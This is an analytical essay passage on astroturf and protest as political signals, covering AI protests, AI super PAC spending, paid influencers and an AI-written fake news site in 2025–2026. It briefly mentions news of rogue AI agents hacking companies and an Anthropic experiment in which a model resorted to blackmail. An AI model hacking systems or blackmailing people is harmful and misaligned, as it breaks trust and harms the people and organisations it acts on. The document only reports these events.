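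Most of the oil workers at the rally probably did oppose the bill, since their jobs depended on oil. But their attendance didn't show how much they cared, because their employers wanted them there and had provided the bus. A senator already knew that many oil workers lived in Houston, so he could reasonably conclude that the rally gave him little new information.

The institute did not hide its support for Energy Citizens, but it had not meant the memo to become public. A senator who knew only that the institute was a sponsor would have known whom to suspect, but not that companies were recruiting their own staff. The recruitment was more important than the sponsorship for interpreting the crowd.

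The Tea Party is a harder case because its sponsors and its members wanted somewhat different things. National groups such as FreedomWorks and Americans for Prosperity promoted its rallies and trained activists, and Fox News publicized them. In April 2009 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, dismissed the movement as AstroTurf. But Skocpol and Williamson found that volunteers ran most of the local groups on very little money. Many members were retired and wanted to keep their Social Security and Medicare benefits, while the national groups wanted to shrink or privatize those programs.

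A legislator who believed Pelosi about the Tea Party rallies would therefore underestimate how angry the marchers were, while one who believed the national groups would think the marchers had endorsed cuts that many of them opposed. The rainfall study suggests that underestimating their anger was a serious mistake, since bigger rallies were followed by far more Republican votes than any sponsor could have bought.

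Perriello saw the same mixture in more than a hundred hours of town hall meetings, mostly about health care, that he held in August 2009. He told the House committee that the vast majority of constituents came of their own free will, with strong concerns on both sides, but that some people came from outside the district and many talking points were orchestrated. He thought it legitimate to make participation easier, for example with a phone call that connects a voter to her representative when she presses 1, but objected when the message she heard first was false. He lost his seat the following year, so at least some of the anger was real, though Democrats lost seats across the country.

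### Comparing the cases

Whether a campaign misleads an official depends on whether its participants are real, whether they hold the view expressed, and whether the official can find out who sponsored it.

| Campaign | Were the participants real? | Did they hold the view expressed? | Was the sponsor disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry comments on net neutrality | No, but the names were | Unknown, since nobody asked | No |
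| Student's comments on net neutrality | No | Only the student | No outside sponsor |
| Forged letters on the climate bill | No | No; the NAACP supported the bill | No |
| Orange shirts in New Orleans | Yes | Unknown, since many were paid to express it | No |
| CiviClick emails | Some were | Some did | No |
| Energy Citizens | Yes | Probably most did | Partly |
| Tea Party | Yes | Yes, but not all of the sponsors' views | Partly |

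No single safeguard would work against all of these. Officials could have caught the forged letters and the industry's net neutrality comments by contacting the people named. That check would have failed in New Orleans, where the actors were real people who could have said they supported the plant. The council would have had to ask whether anyone was paying them, and hope they would ignore their instructions and answer truthfully. A law requiring sponsors to disclose their spending on mobilization would have helped most with Energy Citizens and CiviClick, but it would not have helped with the student.

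A legislator's office can detect fake names on letters by reaching a small sample of signers. If a fifth of the names are fake, an office that reaches thirty randomly chosen signers has a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one fake. Reaching them is harder. The California agency heard back from only 3 percent of the people it contacted, so an office would do better to ask for a working phone number when people submit their comments than to try to track people down afterwards.

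The cases also show that support is easiest to fake when officials tally large numbers of messages and verify few of them. A name cost fifty cents in a proceeding with 22 million comments. Forging a letter to Perriello was riskier, because he knew the organizations and was likely to speak to them. Marches fall in between, because a crowd is hard to fake but a legislator has no list of participants to call.

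### What the known cases leave out

All these campaigns were discovered, and they probably differ from the ones that were not. The lead generators put real people's names on their comments, so the victims could find their names in the FCC's records and complain. Bonner's forgeries named organizations whose leaders knew their congressman. The actors in New Orleans wore matching shirts and talked to a reporter. Klink gave an interview about his success. A sponsor who recruited willing people, paid them discreetly and never boasted would be much harder to catch.

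Exposure also requires someone with the motive and the means to investigate. Edward Markey, who chaired the committee that investigated the forged letters, was a sponsor of the bill the letters opposed. Environmental groups pressed for investigations in California, and a state attorney general had the power to demand documents from broadband companies. Campaigns that have no powerful opponents, or that concern obscure local rules, are less likely to be investigated. The sample may therefore overstate large companies' share of the cheating, and it can't be used to estimate how often cheating happens or succeeds.

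Officials' own suspicions leave even less of a record, because nobody holds a hearing when a legislator mistakes honest letters for fakes and throws them away. Lisa Maatz, who directed public policy for the American Association of University Women, told the House committee that her members went to Capitol Hill every week that Congress was in session. After the forgeries, they feared that offices would not believe they were speaking for the association.

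## The AI demonstrations of 2025 and 2026

PauseAI is an international group that wants to halt development of the most advanced AI systems until developers know how to make them safe. As of spring 2025, none of its protests in Britain had drawn 50 people. In November 2026 it marched through London with several hundred people, or about a thousand by one report.

Other groups had joined in by then. A former film-industry story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion set up Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025. It campaigns mainly about harm that AI already does. In the United States, Stop AI blockades company offices. In August 2026, climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and labor unions launched Irreplaceable, a US nonprofit that wants Congress to regulate AI.

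The table lists some of their protests.

| Date | Place | Organizer | Main demand | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Stop AI | An end to advanced AI development | Three arrests |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | PauseAI | That DeepMind keep its safety promises | A few dozen |
| September 2025 | Anthropic, San Francisco, and Google DeepMind, London | Individuals | That the companies stop racing | Three hunger strikers |
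| February 28, 2026 | King's Cross, London | PauseAI, Pull the Plug and others | A pause, and a public say over AI | About 300 |
| September 17, 2026 | Dreamforce conference, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | An end to the race | About two dozen |
| October 20, 2026 | 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | A freeze until there are rules | About two dozen at OpenAI |
| November 21, 2026 | BBC to Downing Street, London | PauseAI | A halt to advanced AI, and tougher rules | Hundreds, or about 1,000 |
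| December 5, 2026 | BBC to Downing Street, London | Pull the Plug, Extinction Rebellion | Regulation and democratic control | Hundreds |

Protesters also gathered in September 2026 in Poland and at OpenAI's office in Bellevue, Washington. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, Eastman (2026) dismissed that month's protests as manufactured.

### How many people came

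Turnout figures are estimates by reporters or organizers and sometimes differ widely. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report from the February march, put the crowd at about 300 at its peak. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer's account for Extinction Rebellion UK, describes marching with "thousands of other people."

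A legislator who read only the volunteer's account would think the crowd was at least six times as large as the reporter did. But in its own press release, PauseAI (2026) announced "more than 300" marchers, which is close to the reporter's figure. Because PauseAI could have exaggerated and didn't, its future crowd figures deserve some trust.

Reports of the November march also disagree about its size. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (2026) that hundreds of people met outside the BBC and walked to Downing Street. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts the figure at around 1,000 and notes that PauseAI called it the group's largest rally so far.

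In Lohmann's theory, a crowd's influence depends on how its size compares with what people expected, and the organizers had published an expectation. *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), a review by the group's director, Joseph Miller, reports that attendance at its protests had doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, attendance would grow from 300 in February to about 720 in November. PauseAI would be pleasantly surprised by a crowd of 1,000 and disappointed by one of 500.

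But half of the February marchers came with Pull the Plug. A commenter on Miller's review argued that only about 150 people came to demand a pause, and that PauseAI's earlier crowds were too small and uneven to show exponential growth. Growth from 150 at the same rate would give only about 360 people in November, so a crowd of 500 would have beaten expectations. Without a better count and an agreed starting point, a legislator can't tell whether the November march was good or bad news for the movement.

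A sign-up reveals little about whether someone will march. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI's campaign within days in early September 2026, after warnings of human extinction and news of rogue AI agents hacking companies. If "tens of thousands" meant 20,000, and all of the thousand people who may have marched in November were among them, then 19 out of 20 did not march. Many of them may live far from London, but joining a mailing list is still closer to signing a petition than to marching.

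Registering for a particular march is also free, but it predicts attendance much better, probably because people who register have at least checked whether they are busy that day. The commenter on Miller's review found that 227 people had registered with PauseAI for the February march, and about 150 came. For the June 2025 protest, a little over 100 registered and about 75 came.

### What the protesters gave up

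In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and refused food for more than two weeks. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind in London, though Trazzi stopped after about a week. Earlier that year, police had arrested three members of Stop AI for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's office.

The hunger strikes were the most demanding protests in the record, and very few people took part. Three hunger strikers would be unsurprising whether millions of people in a country were deeply worried about AI or only a few hundred. A legislator can conclude that at least three people care enormously, but she may already have assumed that.

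She might also discount them as extremists in Lohmann's sense, people who would protest whatever they learned next. The hunger strikers mainly wanted action from the companies rather than from her. Trazzi asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say that DeepMind would stop if its rivals did. By February 2026, according to PauseAI, Hassabis had said that he would support a pause in principle, though the hunger strike may have had nothing to do with it.

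Some people who give up a lot for the cause did not start out committed to it. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student at the University of Leicester who had begun studying biology, hoping to extend human life. As she learned more about AI, she became convinced it could kill everyone first, perhaps within two years. She put her degree on hold to campaign and now volunteers for PauseAI.

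Rehman would presumably still be in Leicester if she had learned something more reassuring about AI, so her protest depends on what she believes. But because the stakes are so high, the protest is better evidence of how much she cares than of how dangerous AI is. To judge the danger, a legislator would need to ask her which sources she had relied on and read them.

Most marchers gave up a Saturday afternoon, and organizers made attending easier. The sign-up form for the February march, *March Against The Machines* (2026), promised free food and hot drinks at the end. For the December march, Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* (2026) invited groups of friends to book a bus and pay what they could. The food probably attracted few people who didn't care about the cause, because they would still have had to cross London in February. The buses could have attracted more, but passengers still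 had to spend hours travelling.

Head counts don't measure all the effort protesters put in. One of three picture-book authors and illustrators who came to the February march together had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything." That is about as long as attending the march would take someone who had to travel to it, but she would still add only one person to a head count.

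The two most recent American protests in the table took place on weekdays. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people outside the conference on a Thursday morning, and KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported about the same number at OpenAI's office on a Tuesday in October. Weekday timing does not necessarily make a protest a stronger signal. A nurse who attends may lose a shift, but a full-time campaigner gives up nothing, so a weekday crowd may also contain a larger share of people who would have come to any protest. At least two of the people at OpenAI's office, or about one in twelve, were organizers who gave speeches, one from Irreplaceable and one from Stop the AI Race.

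The October protest was part of a national walkout in 50 places. If each had drawn two dozen people, the total would have been about 1,200, or fewer than three for each member of the House of Representatives. Irreplaceable was founded with the help of union and civil rights leaders, who can together reach an enormous number of members. Given that reach, a legislator should have expected more than 24 people outside the best-known AI company in the world. But Irreplaceable was only two months old, and she should not assume that its founders had asked all their members to come.

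### One crowd with several demands

At the February march, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that people worried about safety, labor, art and democracy had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down." Fournes argued that when so many different people agree, it may be time to listen.

People who reach the same view from separate experience add to one another's evidence. An illustrator who has lost work and a computer scientist alarmed by the speed of progress, for example, know different things. But their shared view is vague, and a legislator has to vote on a particular bill. The illustrator may not care about the bill the computer scientist wants.

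The February marchers wanted many things. PauseAI asked the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause. Pull the Plug wanted citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would make legally binding decisions about how companies develop AI. A musician suggested licensing AI for legitimate uses only. One speaker, an academic who had won a court case against Apple over its App Store, hardly mentioned AI. Transformer's reporter found that the environment was among the most prominent concerns, and that people there hadn't been following that week's main AI story, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

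Suppose a legislator deciding how to vote on a pause knows only that between a fifth and four-fifths of the 300 marchers wanted one. That could be anywhere from 60 to 240 people. Miller's statement that the two main groups came in equal numbers would narrow this to about 150 if nobody who came with Pull the Plug wanted a pause, but some did. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer summed up the march's demand as "a pause." However, she went on to describe a collective intake of breath, which may not be what PauseAI means by an international agreement to stop building more powerful systems.

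The December march was even more mixed. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright, pressure on public services and damage to the environment, and asked people to choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. A legislator could have learned more from separate counts of the blocs than from the total. If 200 people in a march of 400 were in the trade union bloc, for example, she could conclude that jobs brought out more people than the climate did, or at least that the unions had organized better.

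Two marches in London almost provided a cleaner comparison by accident. PauseAI's on November 21 and Pull the Plug's on December 5 were both on a Saturday and went from the BBC to Downing Street, so joining either took a Londoner about as much time and effort. PauseAI concentrates on the dangers of future systems and puts its main demand in its name, while Pull the Plug concentrates on present harm. The difference in turnout should therefore give some indication of which concern more people will act on.

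Reporters described both crowds as "hundreds," so their reports don't show which was larger. If PauseAI's really numbered 1,000, it was probably the larger. Some people may have marched on both days, and others may have decided that one march in the cold was enough. The test would still be easy to repeat, since it would mainly require a volunteer with a clicker to count marchers at the BBC.

Miller's review describes job losses and autonomous weapons as a good stepping stone towards worrying about extinction, and presents all these risks as points on one spectrum. That may be the right way to recruit people, but it leaves a legislator unsure which of these risks each marcher is worried about. In Wouters and Walgrave's experiment, Belgian politicians responded more to a united crowd, so an organizer who broadens a march should expect more marchers but somewhat less influence per marcher.

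### Protest by people who work on AI

Employees of AI companies may have seen how the systems behave before the public does, so they can give legislators information that other protesters can't. They also have more to lose. In 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI was advancing so fast that it could soon wipe out humanity. Rehman helped organize an emergency protest in response. Miller told Foot that after three years of steady growth, everything had changed within a week.

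Giving up a job at a leading AI company is a costly signal, but how much to infer from it depends on how many people would have resigned anyway. At a large company, the most pessimistic employee may resign even if the systems are fairly safe. Suppose that an average of one employee a year would resign with a public warning if the company's systems were fairly safe, and three if they were dangerous. Under a Poisson distribution, exactly one resignation in a year is about 2.5 times as likely if the systems are fairly safe, because a dangerous company would usually lose more people. Five resignations are about 33 times as likely if the systems are dangerous.

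Now suppose that researchers must give up so much to resign that hardly any do. In a typical year, the chance of a resignation is about one in ten if the systems are fairly safe and about three in ten if they are dangerous. A single resignation then favors "dangerous" by about 2.5 to 1. A resignation can therefore be evidence of either danger or safety, depending on how much the researcher gave up. A legislator who hears of one should ask what the researcher gave up, whether colleagues had the same information, and whether those colleagues stayed because they disagreed or because they couldn't afford to leave.

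A policymaker weighing a researcher's resignation should also ask him what he saw. A researcher can testify, name an experiment and answer questions. If the facts check out, she no longer needs to infer anything from the resignation. What he gave up by resigning matters most when he can't share the facts, for example because they are confidential, and she has to decide whether to believe him.

The people who marched because of a researcher's warning showed that the public cares about it, but their protest is not further evidence that AI is dangerous.

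Warnings can also change as people repeat them. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that the protesters at Downing Street in mid-September had taken up an Anthropic researcher's warning of a more than 10 percent chance of human extinction within a decade. Foot, covering the same protest, wrote of a 10 percent chance by the end of the decade. The first period ends in 2036 and the second in about 2030. These may have been two different warnings, or one that somebody misremembered. Miller thought 10 percent was "somewhat optimistic" if there was no pause. A legislator listening at the gates could not have told which of these numbers came from someone with inside knowledge.

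### Opposition to data centers

Thirty-five of the people at the December march came by coach from north Devon, roughly 200 miles away, according to *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Royle, 2026), a report in a socialist newspaper that supported the protesters. They opposed a company's plan for a huge data center and battery storage site near Great Torrington. One of them, a farmer and local councillor named Cheryl, worried that the site would use billions of liters of water in a drought. The company says its cooling system recycles water and won't drain the local supply.

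Another campaigner told the newspaper that the whole town was against the plan. Thirty-five people can't show that, but hundreds had also attended public meetings at home, and the two figures together allow an estimate of local opposition. If 300 people went to a two-hour meeting and the trip to London took twelve hours, the earlier formula relating turnout to breadth and intensity implies that about 460 local people would give up some time over the data center, with an average of between four and five hours each. The estimate is very rough, because "hundreds" is vague and some people may have stayed at home because a neighbor was going, but nobody can work out even this much about the rest of the march.

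The 35 people in the coach party also all came from one place, the data center area of north Devon, so they had the same MP. That is enough constituents to fill a meeting room and to merit a reply. If PauseAI drew 1,000 people in November and they came evenly from all over Britain, each of the 650 MPs would have had one or two constituents there, though most of the protesters probably lived in or near London.

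Local councils have acted on this kind of opposition. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large data center after residents packed public meetings to oppose it. The developer kept pursuing the project outside the city. At a hearing like that, officials know what the question is, most attendees live nearby, and each has given up an evening. Such turnout is harder to fake than a pile of emails, though the actors in New Orleans showed that it can be done.

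But a council can refuse one building in one evening and send the developer elsewhere, while a national legislator who wants to pause AI needs a majority and probably several other countries. Officials will grant the easier request more often, even if residents and marchers are equally convincing. A council's vote therefore doesn't prove that its members learned more from residents than a legislator could learn from a march.

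National governments can also overrule a local council that sides with residents. In east London, residents and the council objected to a plan for offices, luxury housing and a data center on the site of an old brewery. A campaigner told the December rally that the housing minister, Angela Rayner, had disregarded their objections and pushed the plan through.

Opposition to data centers is weak evidence of concern about other AI risks. Most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll didn't want a data center in their community, but many of them would presumably feel the same about a warehouse that used as much water and power. Protesters outside OpenAI in October carried a sign reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers" next to one that read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech." Someone carrying the first sign may have no opinion about superintelligence.

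### How legislators have responded

British politicians have taken up several of PauseAI's causes. In August 2025, more than 60 signed its open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. That December, some of them spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that PauseAI had proposed. The group sent a memo to every member of the House of Commons beforehand and drafted some of the speeches.

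All this was lobbying, and it came before the group had held a large march, so crowds aren't needed to explain it. Miller's review mentions the letter, the debate and a film screening in Parliament, but no politician who cited a protest as a reason for acting on AI. An organizer looking for donors would have been glad to quote one. The review predates the larger crowds of autumn 2026, so politicians may have cited protests since.

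Even the lobbying may have achieved less than the list suggests. Miller points out that a couple of months after the letter, Google gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced systems, early access to its Gemini 3 Pro model, which it had failed to do for an earlier model. But Google may have intended to do that anyway. The commenter on the review asked how many members had come to the film, and remembered Miller saying one or two.

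The insider's warning in September 2026 is more likely than the protests to have moved politicians. On September 12, IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament were pressing the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards on superintelligent AI. The headline connected their appeal to the warning from inside Anthropic. PauseAI's protest at Downing Street came three days later, so it can't have prompted the appeal. Politicians and protesters were probably reacting to the same news.

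A parliamentary human rights committee has also called for an AI law and an independent regulator. Anadolu Ajansı mentioned this at the end of its report on the November march, but did not indicate that the committee had considered the marchers. Cheryl, the only elected politician Royle quotes on the December march, was taking part in it.

Miller's plans include two scenarios. In one, protests keep doubling in size until a million people march through Westminster after an AI disaster. Without the disaster, protests that started at 1,000 people and doubled every seven months would take almost six years to reach a million. In the other, 20 PauseAI volunteers in each member of Parliament's constituency ask for a meeting and all turn up. The surveys of congressional staff suggest the second plan would be more effective, and it needs only about 13,000 people.

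## Funded and faked advocacy about AI

A member of Parliament who finds 20 PauseAI volunteers at her office may wonder who sent them. In 2026, the AI industry's allies said that protests about AI were manufactured, and its critics said that the industry's backers were buying elections, influencers and reporters. Much of the evidence comes from groups or outlets with a stake in the argument.

### Two networks of election money

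Super PACs are US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they work independently of candidates. The AI money in the 2026 midterms came mainly from two super PAC networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. The table combines figures from *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

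| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna; the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Known donations | $125 million | $40 million from Anthropic, $1 million from Amodei |
| Committee for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Committee for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
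| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI donors have given more than $180 million to groups of this kind. The center wants stricter campaign finance laws.

Leading the Future is a super PAC, so it has to name its donors in public filings. The rival network, which campaigns for more oversight of AI, is less transparent about its donors because the nonprofit at its center, Public First Action, doesn't have to name them. Public First Action gave its three super PACs about $24 million, and their filings list only the nonprofit as the source. Anthropic announced its own gifts, but other donors could give anonymously.

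Leading the Future's spending is harder to follow than its income. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation for The Intercept, reports that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept.

According to Sledge, Anthropic gave money to Public First Action on the condition that it not be spent on elections. Such a condition restricts a group less than it seems to. For example, a nonprofit with $20 million in restricted money and $5 million in unrestricted money can pay all its staff from the $20 million and give the entire $5 million to super PACs.

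OpenAI likewise says that it has given Leading the Future nothing and that the Brockmans donate in a personal capacity. Obsolete, a newsletter whose author has a forthcoming book about the AI industry, gives several reasons to doubt that the separation is complete. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped set up the network, though he says he is not involved in running it. Brockman told WIRED that his donations served OpenAI's mission. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. This evidence suggests that legislators already discount what the network tells them because they see it as coming from a company with a stake in the outcome, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI directs the network.

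Each network presents itself as a response to the other side. Leading the Future's two leaders described "a vast force out there" trying to slow AI down, in a statement quoted in Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Public First started a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Leading the Future says it supports regulation as long as Congress takes the lead, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

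Voters would have learned little about this disagreement from the ads. Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that Leading the Future's committees praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and a Republican in Texas for being a "MAGA warrior." Public First's committees also adapted their message on Donald Trump to their audience. None of these ads mentioned AI, so a legislator can't infer from the winners what voters thought about it. She can infer from the spending that the donors care a great deal, as in Lohmann's model of contributions, but that is probably not new information to her.

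### What the election money achieved

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act to regulate AI, ran for Congress in a Manhattan district and came second in the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future had spent money to defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Public First spent nearly twice as much on the race, but its candidate, Bores, lost. Its money may have failed to persuade voters, or it may have brought him closer to winning. His opponents' ads may also have helped him by making him famous. One primary isn't enough evidence to tell which of these happened. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ..."

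The larger effect may have been on politicians who weren't in the race. Bores warned that the attacks would deter other legislators from regulating AI. Transformer reported that, shortly after the first ads against Bores, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was considering weakening the RAISE Act, but the timing alone doesn't show that the ads were the reason. If the ads deterred other legislators, that would leave little trace, because nobody records the bills that politicians decide not to introduce.

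The networks became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told him that the groups had realized how unpopular AI was. One worked for Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate money in politics and was a partner in Irreplaceable's October walkout.

A super PAC can also back likely winners to earn their gratitude and improve its own record. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) describes how this worked for Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that shares a spokesman with Leading the Future. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. It could still advertise a success rate of about 92 percent. A legislator who feared Fairshake because of that figure would have overestimated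 its success in competitive races.

Leading the Future spent more on the Senate race in South Carolina than on any other competitive general election race. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham, who lost to Annie Andrews. Andrews had called her "Data Center Darline." Stan notes that most Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost. But Democrats won control of Congress that night (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and many of these Republicans might have lost regardless of who paid for their ads. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

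### Paid influencers

Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, tried to reach the public through influencers. Its campaign became public because a marketing agency offered money to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who reports on influencers and politics. As Obsolete recounts, Lorenz wrote in WIRED in May 2026 that agencies were offering creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. A staffer at the agency running the campaign said the goal was to shift public debate subtly. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* repeats WIRED's account and does not independently confirm it.

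A creator who takes the money without disclosing it is astroturfing, even if she sincerely worries about China, because her followers will believe she chose the subject herself.

A later investigation found a larger operation. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles about AI over more than a year. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog that criticizes AI companies, but it published the data behind the article. Its evidence was that the influencers' links all passed through a tracking address that Urban Legend appeared to use. Urban Legend is a marketing firm whose terms promised creators a fee for each result, such as a click or a sign-up. The firm declined to comment.

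The investigation found at least two dozen AI campaigns, and only three promoted a cautious or pro-safety article. Most of the posts did not mention a sponsor, but one disclosed that it was an ad and named Build American AI. Other campaigns had connections to Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit linked to David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI. The evidence for these connections is weaker, because it is partly that influencers promoted articles by the group's senior policy adviser, which somebody else could have paid for. The sponsors also disagreed with one another, since many campaigns attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke."

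Safety groups pay creators too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes three examples. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60 percent of their work in that time was about AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, has funded 30 projects, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsored an episode of the popular YouTube series SciShow.

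A single paid collaboration brought ControlAI 1.6 million views, while all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 combined. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, defends the method as a way to close a "massive awareness gap." ControlAI talked to a reporter about its sponsorship and Urban Legend would not, but in both cases a viewer who sees no label on a video can't tell that it was sponsored.

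A million views of a video about AI risk are not evidence that a million people are concerned. If a viewer later spends a Saturday marching, her participation is still informative, although she is relying on whatever information the video's maker chose to include. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told the fellows that one of his videos, about an Anthropic experiment, had flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder," based on a detail in the research paper. It then drew 10 million views.

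### Invented reporters

In April 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that supports AI regulation, received an email from a reporter named Michael Chen asking for comment. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (2026) concluded that Chen almost certainly did not exist. His supposed employer, The Wire by Acutus, had published 94 articles in under four months without naming any writers or editors.

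An AI-detection program classified 69 percent of the articles as wholly AI-generated and another 28 percent as partly AI-generated. Such programs can be wrong, but the site's code also included a button labeled "Generate Story Draft" and a box for background information for the AI to use. Editing typically took less than a minute, and the site published 42 articles that its automated reviewer had marked as needing revision.

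There is less evidence about who was responsible. Acutus also published articles about pharmacies, nuclear energy and franchising, so it may have had several clients. After the investigation connected Acutus to a contractor for Build American AI, Leading the Future said that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge" and that it had ended the relationship. That may be true, but a sponsor can benefit from a contractor's deception without ordering it, as in the net neutrality case.

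Acutus offered its articles free to other publishers, so a legislator's aide could have read one in a local newspaper and taken it for independent reporting on what experts or voters thought.

### Accounts posing as the other side

Lorenz and the Midas Project's Tyler Johnston later connected Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X, according to Obsolete. One, "Doomers are dumb," mocked people who fear AI. The other, "John Doomer," pretended to be one of them. Two weeks before somebody attacked Altman's home, it posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911."

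The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that opposes the industry's lobbying, went further in a newsletter headlined *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*. The newsletter's text ties the accounts only to people connected to Leading the Future, a weaker claim than the headline's. Neither newsletter quotes a response about the accounts from Leading the Future or Build American AI. "John Doomer" may have begun as a parody, though an aide who saw only a screenshot might not realize that.

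The operator of a false-flag account pretends to belong to the opposing side in order to discredit it. Ordinary astroturf adds imaginary supporters to the sponsor's own side, and a legislator who learns they are fake can discount them. A false-flag account makes her distrust real people on the opposing side. It may also deter some of them from protesting, because fewer parents and nurses will join a march if they think their neighbors will associate them with rifles.

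In the earlier city of 100,000, suppose concern is broad, but half of the 10,000 people who march only if they are concerned now stay home because they fear being associated with the other marchers. The typical crowd falls from 12,000 to 8,500. A legislator who doesn't know why the crowd shrank will treat the smaller crowd as evidence of about 400 to 1 that concern is narrow. She can't correct the count by subtracting fake marchers, because there are none.

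There is no evidence that "John Doomer" deterred anyone from protesting. The Tech Oversight Project says that almost no one except Leading the Future's affiliates spread the network's posts, which suggests a small audience. But the account appeared when real protesters were already under suspicion. Fortune (2026) reported that, about five months before the attack on Altman's home, callers had told police that a co-founder of Stop AI was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices. PauseAI US's director, Holly Elmore, said she had earlier expelled Stop AI's founders because they wanted to break the law. Lehane blamed "doomers" and their rhetoric for the attack.

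In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI's chief executive and his co-authors list violence by people associated with the movement, including "false flag operations," among the movement's main risks. They promise to dissociate PauseAI publicly from anyone who advocates violence, and expect catastrophic damage if they act too slowly. A legislator who receives a screenshot appearing to link PauseAI to violence could check it against a prompt public statement.

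### Who funds the safety movement and its protests

Two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose philanthropy is called Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the cause in the past decade. Most of this effort went into persuading elite institutions, and it supplied staff to AI companies, universities, think tanks and government. Coefficient Giving declined to comment to the newspaper, and Tallinn did not respond.

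Moskovitz and Tallinn also invested early in Anthropic, so critics can ask whether the groups the two men support favor rules that would help Anthropic against its rivals. Crozier (2026) makes a charge of this kind in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. The concern is reasonable when a group wants rules Anthropic could easily meet, but much less persuasive when a group wants to halt all advanced AI development, including Anthropic's. Anthropic says that every AI company, including itself, needs more scrutiny.

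The protest groups appear to have far less money. PauseAI says it spends its funds on staff, travel, materials, marketing, and small grants to volunteers who organize events or make content. In an undated plan, PauseAI reported a bank balance of around €90,000 and more than €40,000 in grants to volunteers, and said almost everyone worked unpaid. It has since hired a core staff.

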